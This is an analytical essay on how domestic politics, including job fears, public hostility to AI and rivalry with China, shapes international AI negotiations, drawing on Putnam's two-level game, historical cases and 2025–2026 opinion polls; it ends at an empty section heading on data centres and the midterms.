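# Domestic political pressure and AI diplomacy: job fears, public hostility to AI, and resistance to American dominance

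## How politics at home enters an international negotiation

AI diplomacy is bargaining between governments over the development, use and sale of artificial intelligence. It covers issues from limits on the most capable systems to the export of advanced chips. American and Chinese companies build the strongest systems, so most of the hard bargaining involves the United States, China or both. Domestic political pressure is anything voters, workers, companies, legislators or a ruling party do to make their government take a position abroad or to stop it from taking one.

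Many people fear that AI will take their jobs, or dislike the technology and the companies that sell it. Many governments outside the United States worry that American firms will gain a lead nobody can reverse. Fear of job losses and fear of American dominance could each increase or reduce support for an international agreement. Workers who expect to lose their jobs might want every country to slow down, or they might want their own country's industry to win so that the remaining jobs stay there. A government that fears American dominance might ask for common rules, or it might spend heavily on its own AI and reject any rule that would slow that work.

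Political scientists usually approach the role of domestic politics in negotiations through Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which treats diplomacy as a "two-level game" in which a leader must reach terms that both the other government and decisive groups at home will accept.

### The two-level game

Putnam pictures the leader at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at the international table, and party figures, legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the domestic one. A move that makes sense at one table can be ruinous at the other. Higher energy prices, for example, might satisfy an ally but lose an election. Leaders can vary their rhetoric a little between the two audiences, but "either energy prices rise or they don't."

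Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, agreed to extra government stimulus worth 1 percent of national output. Takeo Fukuda of Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and Jimmy Carter promised to lift American controls on oil prices by the end of 1980. All three policies faced strong opposition at home, but in each government a minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Schmidt acted reluctant in public but privately favoured a stimulus. Without the summit, he probably could not have got it past his finance ministry, his coalition partner and the central bank. Putnam concludes that these changes required both foreign pressure and allies inside each government, though he concedes that it is hard to establish what would have happened otherwise. Still, Bonn suggests that domestic politics can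 help an agreement as well as obstruct it.

Any international deal needs approval at home, which is called ratification. The term covers formal votes, such as the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the US Senate, and informal consent, such as a trade union's willingness to go along with an austerity programme. Ratification need not be democratic. The Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty in 1930, and the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party can reject an AI agreement even though Chinese voters cannot. Sometimes the prospect of refusal is enough to end negotiations. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted an arms-for-hostages deal in the 1980s, but the talks collapsed as soon as the public learned of them.

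Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which the leader meant to keep the promise but could not win the votes at home. Outsiders struggle to tell the two apart, particularly since a leader who is cheating has good reason to blame the legislature. Approval at home can also lapse after a deal is made. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States joined the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and withdrew in 2018 under a different president, although inspectors' reports showed Iran complying. A country weighing an American promise on AI therefore has to consider whether the next president would keep it, as well as the current one.

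### What sets the room for agreement

A country's win-set is the range of agreements that its decisive domestic groups would accept. Two governments can make a deal only where their win-sets overlap. Wider win-sets are more likely to overlap, so most of the theory is about what widens or narrows them.

One large influence is the cost of having no agreement. When people at home judge a proposed deal, the alternative is no deal, however much they might like a better one. Those who can live comfortably without an agreement are hard to satisfy. Putnam thinks this describes most Americans, because their economy is comparatively self-sufficient, and he expects the United States to make fewer agreements than smaller and more dependent countries and to bargain harder over the ones it makes. (He was writing about the 1980s, and mostly about economics. Whether Americans could live comfortably without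 an agreement on AI is exactly what people disagree about.)

Institutions also affect the size of the win-set. Requiring a two-thirds vote for ratification narrows it, and strong party discipline widens it. A leader largely insulated from domestic pressure has a very wide win-set, which is partly a handicap because a diplomat from an entrenched dictatorship cannot plausibly claim that voters would reject a deal.

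Then there is the question of what people at home disagree about. In some negotiations they all want the same thing and differ only over how long to hold out for it. Few Americans would have complained that an arms treaty cut the Soviet arsenal too deeply. In such cases hard-liners at home simply make agreement more difficult. In other negotiations people at home want opposite things, and division can then help. Putnam gives some arithmetic for this. Take two possible deals, A and B:

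- Suppose 45 percent of a country would accept A but prefer no deal to B, another 45 percent would accept B but prefer no deal to A, and the remaining 10 percent would take either. Both deals can win 55 percent.
- Now suppose 90 percent would accept A but prefer no deal to B, and 10 percent would take either. Only A can pass.

A negotiator has more options when the country is divided at home. Countries are probably more divided over AI than they were over arms control, since a union may want a restriction that a chipmaker opposes.

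Salience is the weight voters give an issue when they choose whom to support, which is different from their opinion on it. A voter can tell a pollster that AI needs strict limits and then vote entirely on the price of food, and a politician who knows this will not worry much about the poll. Putnam argues that "politicization", which is close to salience but not identical, often shrinks the win-set. While few people follow an issue, the leader is fairly free to negotiate. As it becomes politicised, new groups join in, and they often worry less than the specialists about what happens if the talks fail. He interprets the fight over the Panama Canal treaty this way.

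That argument depends on who the newcomers are. If people take up an issue because the status quo frightens them, they will fear the talks failing, and more public pressure should make agreement easier. Growing public attention to AI could therefore help or hurt an agreement, and a poll on attitudes alone will not show which.

### A worked example

Imagine that every possible AI agreement has a place on a scale from 0, meaning no limits on AI, to 10, meaning a full halt. The numbers are invented, and a real agreement would have many parts that do not fit on one line. The decisive groups in the United States would accept anything from 2 to 6, and the American negotiator wants as low a number as possible. Those in China would accept anything from 4 to 8, and for the sake of the example the Chinese negotiator wants a higher number. The possible deals lie between 4 and 6. Three changes in American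 politics would have quite different effects:

| What happens in the United States | American range | Chinese range | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2 to 6 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 6 |
| The public demands limits | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| Fear of losing a race takes hold | 2 to 3 | 4 to 8 | None |
| The legislature rejects anything above 4.5 | 2 to 4.5 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 4.5 |

When the public demands limits, the American range moves up the scale without getting any wider, and its overlap with China's range doubles. The president can no longer win support at home for a weak agreement at 2 or 3, but loses nothing by this, because China would never have signed one. The president's disadvantage is that China can now hold out for 7, and American negotiators can no longer reply that the country would refuse. Public pressure has made a deal more likely, but less attractive to a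 president who wanted light limits.

In this version, fear of losing a race leaves a gap between the Americans, who would sign at 3, and the Chinese, who would sign at 4. Their diplomats could meet for years without reaching a deal, even if both sides sincerely want one.

The stubborn legislature makes a deal less likely, but it also helps the American negotiator. It removes every outcome between 4.5 and 6, the ones China liked best. If the two sides split the difference, they would now settle at 4.25 instead of 5. Putnam takes this point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that negotiators often gain power from being visibly unable to concede. American officials used this tactic openly in the Panama talks, warning several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if the legislature lowered its ceiling from 4.5 to 3.9, the overlap would disappear and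 no deal would be possible.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage is real. Meunier and co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the constraints its institutions place on negotiators. Koenig and Slapin (2004) found that in the EU's own treaty negotiations, a hawkish parliament could strengthen a government's position. Countries that combined one with moderate internal divisions did best, while highly divided governments did badly. This evidence comes from friendly governments bargaining over trade and treaty texts, and it may not apply to rivals negotiating over a military and economic technology.

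The outcome also depends on whether the other side is constrained. In the formal model in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, a negotiator under a high constraint gets the better deal when the other's constraint is only low or medium. In the example, if the party leadership in Beijing ruled out anything below 5 while Congress ruled out anything above 4.5, no deal would be possible. When the two sides lack full information about each other, the result in the model can be the opposite of what Schelling's argument predicts.

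Negotiators normally lack information about one another's limits. Putnam reports that those at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. Each side also has a motive to understate what it could accept. China does not know what range of terms the United States would ratify, so it may take the American ceiling of 4.5 for a bluff and insist on 5. The talks would then fail even though both countries would have ratified 4.25. A leader who really faces a ceiling therefore needs a way to prove it. Before Bonn, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany and then explained his political problems to Schmidt in person, to convince him that oil price controls could not be lifted at once but could be lifted by 1981.

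In the model from *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), a hawkish leader can renegotiate from strength after an election because, unlike a dove, a hawk can credibly threaten to walk away. But if voters look ahead when choosing between candidates, that strength can lead hawks to reject a deal now that would have benefited both countries. In extreme cases, hawks accept worse terms than a dove would have.

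Governments also try to change the range of deals that other governments can get approved at home, by courting opinion leaders abroad or applying pressure in public. Putnam calls the effect of foreign pressure on domestic opinion "reverberation" and thinks it usually helps the parties reach agreement, as it did in Germany in 1978. He expects it to backfire more often when the audience sees the source of the pressure as an adversary. By that reasoning, an American campaign to make China accept limits on AI could narrow the range of deals China can accept.

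A leader can veto even a deal that both countries would ratify. In 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate favoured the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted. President Woodrow Wilson rejected the reservations, and the United States never ratified the treaty. The ranges in the table therefore show which deals are possible, not whether anyone will make them.

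### The nuclear freeze

Fear of nuclear war affected American politics in the early 1980s roughly as public demand for limits does in the example. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Nearly a million people rallied for the idea in New York in June 1982, and that autumn it won referendums in nine of the ten states that held them, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Ronald Reagan fought the campaign but changed his language. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and told the protesters "I'm with you" (Reagan Library, 1982). He never agreed to a freeze, but in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles.

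Historians dispute whether the nuclear freeze campaign influenced Reagan. Wittner says it did, and quotes Reagan telling his secretary of state in 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, agrees, citing a new history of the campaign that draws on declassified White House memos. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, thinks such accounts give the movement too much credit. He argues that the White House saw the freeze as an electoral problem, tried to split its religious supporters from its secular ones over abortion, and continued the arms buildup. He also doubts that public support was deep, since 74 percent of Americans favoured a freeze in April 1982 but 56 percent had no opinion of Reagan's own disarmament policies.

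The rival explanation is that Reagan himself wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, traces this wish back to 1945. The historian Melvyn Leffler also treats Reagan's abolitionism as central, along with Gorbachev's willingness to work with him.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) found statistically that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. Protest may well explain why the United States sought negotiations, while Reagan and Gorbachev account for the content of the agreements they signed.

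A new negotiating position may not reflect a change of heart. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. An American official joked that the idea came from protesters' banners, according to an account on the History News Network, which describes the offer as a way to undermine the protesters. Peterson says the offer's chief advocate inside the government wanted Moscow to refuse it.

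### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

Fear of job losses helped defeat the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Twelve countries, among them the United States and Japan but not China, signed this trade agreement in February 2016. It needed a majority in both houses of Congress, which never voted on it. By that summer both main presidential candidates opposed it, though Hillary Clinton had praised it as secretary of state. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, days after taking office.

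Much of the hostility came from earlier experience. Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* (2025) describes the "China shock", in which American factory workers lost their jobs to globalisation and could not find equally good ones. It warns that AI could do the same to office workers and feed populism again. The new agreement had not caused the earlier losses, but its opponents campaigned against it by pointing to the record of older trade deals.

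Putnam described this situation almost thirty years earlier. A trade deal might help Silicon Valley and harm Aliquippa, a steel town in Pennsylvania, and a leader's support for it depends on whose votes the leader needs. In 2016 both candidates needed Pennsylvania. The agreement's gains would have been spread thinly across the country, while the feared losses were concentrated in particular towns and industries. People who expect to lose a lot tend to press harder than people who expect to gain a little.

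Fear of job losses was only one source of opposition to the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Trump had attacked American trade policy since the 1980s, some Republicans in Congress disliked the terms for drug patents, and many Democrats objected to tribunals in which foreign companies could sue governments. Any of these might have defeated the agreement in a close vote. The other eleven countries signed a revised version in 2018 and went ahead without the United States. Limits on AI probably could not survive a similar withdrawal if the country that left was building the most powerful systems.

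### Who is ahead, and who can cut off whom

How much a country stands to lose without an AI agreement depends heavily on who is ahead. A government has strong reason to want a deal if it expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough for one country to impose its will on all the others. It may see little reason to sign if it expects to gain that lead itself. A middle power, such as Canada or France, is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI.

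An export control is a legal restriction on passing a technology to foreigners. In AI it can cover chips, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the use of a model over the internet. Governments coordinate some controls. Wasil and colleagues describe the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states consult on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. A government can also impose a control on its own, which changes the situation that everyone who depended on the technology will face if there is no agreement.

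### Telling pressure from influence

It is much easier to show that a pressure existed than to show that it changed a government's position. What governments say about the matter is poor evidence. One experienced British diplomat, whom Putnam quotes, called complaints about domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation." Schmidt did the reverse at Bonn and let foreigners take the blame for something he wanted. Four questions help with any case, whether it concerns a local protest against a data centre or the three meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026:

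1. Who pressed? "The public" is rarely a good enough answer. A union, a group of legislators and a chip company want different things, and a small group with a lot at stake can outweigh a large majority that barely cares.
2. Through what channel did the pressure reach the negotiators? It might be a vote, a budget, a court case or a leader's fear of the next election. *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy*, which compares protest under Eisenhower, Kennedy and Reagan, finds four mechanisms by which campaigners can affect policy, each effective under different conditions. If nobody can name a channel, the case for influence is weak.
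3. What did the government do differently? A changed offer, a delayed signature or a new demand counts for more than a change of tone. Even an offer needs checking, as the missile proposal of 1981 shows, because a government may make one in the hope that the other side will refuse.
4. What else could explain it? The leader may have wanted the policy all along, the other country may have changed its terms, or a company may have lobbied for the same result. Timing helps here. A shift that began before the pressure did must have had some other cause, at least at the start.

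## What surveys say about job fears, hostility to AI and rivalry with China

Sixty-four percent of American adults think AI is developing too fast in the United States, and 8 percent think it is developing too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said AI is developing too fast.

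AP-NORC also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten people called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Slightly under half said so of competing with China, which ranked just behind promoting innovation, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the Associated Press story on the poll. People rated each aim separately, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up for any of them. A science teacher in Utah told the reporters that she disliked the usual reasoning about China, which she summed up as "they're doing it, so we have to do it."

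Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm on their own. These fears call for different agreements. Governments worried about misuse would try to keep powerful systems away from dangerous users, as they do with export controls, while those worried about losing control of AI would have to limit what their own companies build, which is much harder to get a domestic industry to accept.

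Quinnipiac also gave people four options for what AI companies in the United States should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, similarly reports that Americans favour slowing AI development but oppose stopping it. Quinnipiac's question was about American companies, so the results don't show whether people want the government to negotiate with China about a slowdown.

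Attitudes to AI have worsened recently, at least on some measures. Nearly four in ten adults told Bentley University and Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Opinion had been improving for two years before that. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since March.

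Polls differ on which age groups worry most about AI. Gallup (2026) says the turn against AI is especially pronounced among young adults, and AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, reported in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 73 percent of those 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41 percent of those aged 18 to 34. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which older voters were also more supportive of regulation. These results may differ only because the questions did. It may also matter that Gallup and AP-NORC surveyed adults in general while the other two surveyed voters, since young people who vote may be less hostile to AI than young people who do not. If so, politicians hear less of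 the hostility than polls of all adults would suggest.

### Fear of job losses and the employment data

In mid-May 2026, CBS News asked 2,064 adults how AI would affect the total number of American jobs. Sixty-five percent expected fewer jobs, 18 percent expected more and 17 percent expected no effect (CBS News, 2026). In the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. When Bentley and Gallup asked about the next decade, nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs and only 6 percent expected more. People can imagine more losses over a longer period, so the higher figure need not mean that fear grew between the polls.

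These questions are all about the total number of jobs in the country. A nurse or a plumber could expect that total to fall and still feel safe. The fight over the Trans-Pacific Partnership suggests that people who expect to lose a lot themselves push much harder than people with a general worry, and answers about the national total don't show which group a person belongs to.

So far, few job losses have been traced to AI. The Washington Times (2026) cites a count by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, of about 12,700 jobs lost to AI and 119,900 created through AI data centres. The losses amount to fewer than one in 10,000 American workers. The newspaper also cites a survey by Careerminds, a workforce company, which found that roughly a third of companies that had made AI-focused layoffs later rehired for 25 to 50 percent of the roles they had cut. Content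 writers, software engineers and customer service staff were among those who got work back, after customers complained.

Layoff counts leave out jobs that employers never filled. A company that uses AI to do the work of its junior staff may stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

Such job losses are hard to attribute to AI, because hiring also falls for other reasons. Interest rates rose steeply from 2022, and many technology companies had hired more people during the pandemic than they needed. Either could have reduced office hiring even without AI. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare employers or occupations that use AI heavily with similar ones that do not.

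Fears about jobs can affect politics before researchers establish whether AI is to blame. A graduate who cannot find a first office job in 2026 may blame AI whether or not a statistician would. Data centres have created more jobs than AI has visibly destroyed, but that matters little to such graduates, because those jobs are more likely to go to builders and electricians than to copywriters.

### Who Americans think is ahead

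The Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in late June 2026 which country is more advanced in developing AI. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36 percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said they were about equal and 33 percent were not sure. The most common answer is probably wrong, because American companies make the most capable models. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely than others to say the United States was ahead (16 percent compared with 9 percent), but just as likely to say China was.

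In the same survey, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all. The parties differ far more on this than on human control of AI. Among Republicans, 54 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The gap between age groups is even larger, with 26 percent of adults under 30 giving one of those answers, compared with 56 percent of those 65 and over.

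If people believe China is ahead, having no agreement looks worse to them, because an unrestricted race would favour China. By Putnam's reasoning, they should then accept more deals. But they could equally conclude that the United States has to catch up before it agrees to any limit. Pew's published breakdowns do not include how people who think China is ahead answered the question about American leadership, so they do not show which response is more common.

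Worrying about China is also different from wanting America to lead. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 adults by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or above, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.56, so one accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the other. Plenty of people would dislike a Chinese lead without caring much about an American one. An agreement that kept either country from pulling far ahead might be acceptable to them.

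Americans' general hostility to China has been falling. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which surveys Americans about foreign policy, reports that more than half now support cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans, and that most younger Americans do not see China as a critical threat. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that half of Americans do consider AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next decade. Young adults are unenthusiastic about AI and relatively unworried about China, so they look like natural supporters of an agreement with Beijing, although they tend to vote less than older people.

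### When caution might cost the lead

American opponents of strict AI rules often argue that the rules would give China the lead. Several pollsters have tested this argument by asking people to choose between caution and speed. Gallup did so in 2025, as did Fox News that December (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research put the choice to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and Swartz (2026) describes the result in general terms in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. TechNet, a technology industry lobby, instead asked 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 how concerned they would be if China were winning on AI, without asking them to weigh that concern against caution (*National Tracking Poll*, 2025).

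| Poll | What people weighed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keeping rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80 percent for rules, 9 percent for speed |
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |
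| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the United States might cede its lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Requiring independent safety standards even if they slow development | 86 percent in favour, 9 percent against |
| TechNet, November 2025 | Concern if adversaries like China were winning the AI race | 69 percent concerned |

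The last row is consistent with the others, because the same person can worry about China winning and still prefer careful development. Change Research found this in March 2025, when a majority of voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home. Swartz concludes that when people have to choose, most choose safety.

A reading less favorable to advocates of regulation is that people may pick safety because they do not believe the United States would lose its lead as a result. Change Research said only that the country would "potentially" give up its lead, and anyone who thinks China is already ahead has no lead to lose. The question also did not describe what Chinese dominance might involve for the respondent. A president defending an actual agreement would face opponents who described those consequences at length.

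In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned pollster, asked Americans whether they favoured policies that let the country develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The second time, 33 percent wanted maximum speed, still a minority. The project calls this a 14 percent increase, which probably means 14 percentage points, up from 19 percent.

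The weakness of this method is that people who hear a warning and are then asked the same question again can guess which answer the pollster expects. A survey experiment avoids this by randomly assigning half the participants to read about China, then comparing their answers with those of the other half. If both groups are large enough, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the text.

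The alternative a question offers can affect answers even more than China does. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent preferred the ban and 17 percent preferred no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 21 percent preferred the ban and 66 percent preferred the standards. The effect was smaller for local data centres. Support for banning them was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38 percent when the alternative was one with guardrails.

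This is Putnam's point about the cost of no agreement, in the form of a poll. Whether voters would accept an international halt depends heavily on what they think will happen without one. If Congress does nothing, a halt competes with an ungoverned industry and may look attractive. If Congress passes binding standards, many of the same voters may decide that the standards are enough. Strong rules at home could thus lower the demand for a strong agreement abroad, even though both come from the same fear. (The institute used an opt-in online panel, and its margin of error is 4.2 points. A 42-point drop is far outside that.)

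### Support for an international agreement

Survey respondents split much more evenly over international rules than over safety. Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Balara reports a split of 51 percent to 49, within the 3-point margin of error. Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, and six in ten Republicans preferred acting alone.

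The Republican figure matters more than the national one if an agreement takes the form of a treaty. A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, and neither party is close to holding that many seats, so a president would have to find Republican senators whose voters lean against coordination. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political commitment instead, but a successor can drop it just as easily.

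Small changes in wording produce more support for working with other countries. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 55 percent of likely voters supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26 percent opposed it. Republican support was 49 percent, only six points below Democratic support. The institute's word "allies" excludes China, while Fox's "other countries" could include it. The institute also asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, while Fox asked them to weigh it against American independence. Neither poll mentioned an agreement with Beijing, and an agreement among allies would leave out China, the only other country whose companies build models near the frontier.

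An older result looks more favourable to international bodies. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared American voters with AI experts and found that the most common answer in both groups was that treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations should manage the risks of advanced AI. Fewer people in either group chose technology companies or national governments. However, because the leading answer combined treaties with non-governmental organisations, a voter who chose it did not necessarily support a treaty.

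Respondents to the RAND survey were asked whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above". The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked some form of oversight, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

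Sargent and colleagues then estimated how people's other opinions shifted the odds of each choice relative to "none of the above", adjusting for age, income and sex. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 percent, so a five-point increase roughly doubled them. Each point also raised the odds of choosing private firms by about 11 percent, but had no statistically detectable effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

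Each extra point of importance that people attached to monitoring AI raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23 percent, about twice its effect on choosing the US government. Fear of AI and fear of China were thus linked to support for different institutions, and many Americans have both fears. A campaign that stresses the danger of AI should help an international body, while one that stresses the danger of China should help the US government and the companies. These are correlations, though, and nobody knows whether changing a person's level of concern would change their choice. A "multinational partnership" also does not necessarily include China.

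### What happens when China might cheat

In a survey by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with a potential international agreement to limit AI development. The share was 82 percent among Republicans and 66 percent among Democrats. Only 4 percent of Americans trusted the party a great deal.

People can distrust the other side and still support a deal. Reagan's missile treaty with Gorbachev included inspections because neither government would take the other's word. Someone who expects China to cheat might reject every agreement or might insist on inspectors, and the survey question on trust does not distinguish between the two.

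The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland, comes closest to testing this. In July and August 2025, it interviewed 1,202 adults about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. Unlike in an ordinary poll, respondents read a briefing and judged arguments on both sides before giving their verdict. Experts from each side had reviewed the text beforehand. One argument against the treaty was that if the United States and its allies restrained themselves, enemies who used such weapons could gain the upper hand.

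According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 60 to 64 percent of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing and 74 to 81 percent found the arguments for it convincing, so many must have been persuaded by both. In the end, 74 percent wanted the United States to work for the treaty and for an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 percent a year earlier. There was almost no difference between the parties.

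That is good evidence that a large majority can hear the objection about cheating and still favour a ban. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the proposal included an enforcement agency, which answers part of the objection, and autonomous weapons are an unusually unpopular use of AI. The design also lacks a comparison group that answered without reading the arguments, so there is no way to tell how much the warning about enemies reduced support.

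A better test would describe one agreement limiting the most powerful AI systems and randomly vary the details. Some people would read that China had signed and inspectors could check compliance, others that China had signed but inspectors could not get in, and others that China had refused to sign. None of these polls does that. They show that Americans want caution, distrust China and are split over working with other countries, but not how many would back a verified deal with China.

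### Fear of AI and military AI in nine countries

Outside the United States, too, fear of AI does not always lead people to favour restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) studied support for military AI among 9,000 people in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The polling company Ipsos surveyed them in January 2026.

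Everyone rated six military uses of AI, three involving lethal force and three not. Within each group, AI only supported human decisions in the first use, operated with a human in the loop in the second and acted by itself in the third. The researchers looked at which attitudes correlated with support across the six uses: seeing benefits in AI, seeing risks in it, objecting on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions, or being hawkish about military force.

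People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, with their other attitudes held constant, which is the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that some respondents reason that if AI is dangerous, their own country had better have it. Another possibility is that people who expect AI to be very powerful see both larger risks and more military value in it. Under either explanation, a government cannot assume that a public afraid of AI will want it to give up military AI.

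The benefits people saw in AI were the strongest predictor of support for military AI, followed by hawkishness. Support was also higher among Europeans who distrusted Russia and among people in Britain and the United States who trusted the United States. Differences between countries were moderate, but answers from China should be interpreted with caution because its government censors public debate.

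Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries, which fits the Maryland result. Such weapons are therefore a plausible place to look for an agreement that the public in different countries would accept. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy explained much less of people's attitudes towards the other military uses, so a treaty limited to autonomous killing would have public support that a general limit on military AI might lack.

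Americans cannot count on special goodwill abroad if they want to lead such an effort. Pew reports that people in many countries now view China more positively than the United States. Among Americans, 51 percent think AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7 percent think it will narrow it.

### Opinion and salience

Very large majorities want limits on AI, but it is still unclear how many Americans would base their vote on the issue. Fox News found that 77 percent of voters consider it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute found that 74 percent of respondents expect AI to become a more important political issue than it is today. Neither question asked people to weigh AI against other issues, and someone who calls AI regulation urgent could say the same of health care and food prices.

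Pollsters can measure salience better by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country without offering a list. They can also describe pairs of imaginary candidates who differ on AI, taxes and abortion, and see how often the position on AI decides the choice. In AP-NORC's ranking of aims for AI policy, respondents put protecting workers well ahead of competing with China, but the ranking does not show how AI policy compares in importance with everything else a government does.

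Even voters who care a great deal about AI may not know which party to support. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party to handle AI better, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party, and 39 percent thought neither could do a good job. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but disapproval does a president little political harm if the people who disapprove see no better choice or were going to vote against the president's party anyway.

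Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found much less partisan division over AI than over immigration, inflation or the economy. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, sees an opening for whichever party can convince the public that it has the right approach. Division may be low because neither party has yet made AI its own cause, in which case it might grow if one tried to. The parties' voters have already moved apart on American leadership and coordination with other countries, which both bear directly on diplomacy.

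Low salience would leave a president fairly free to decide whether to make an agreement with China. The president could probably sign one before most voters had formed a view, or could decline and ignore the 64 percent. Many opinions also look unsettled. A third of Pew's respondents could not say which country was ahead, and the largest group of RAND's respondents would not name anyone to run advanced AI. Peterson raised a similar doubt about public support for the nuclear freeze.

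The exceptions would be people who expect to lose their own livelihoods. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night. He has more reason than most to vote on the issue, but he also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

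## The American data centre backlash, Congress and the 2026 midterm elections

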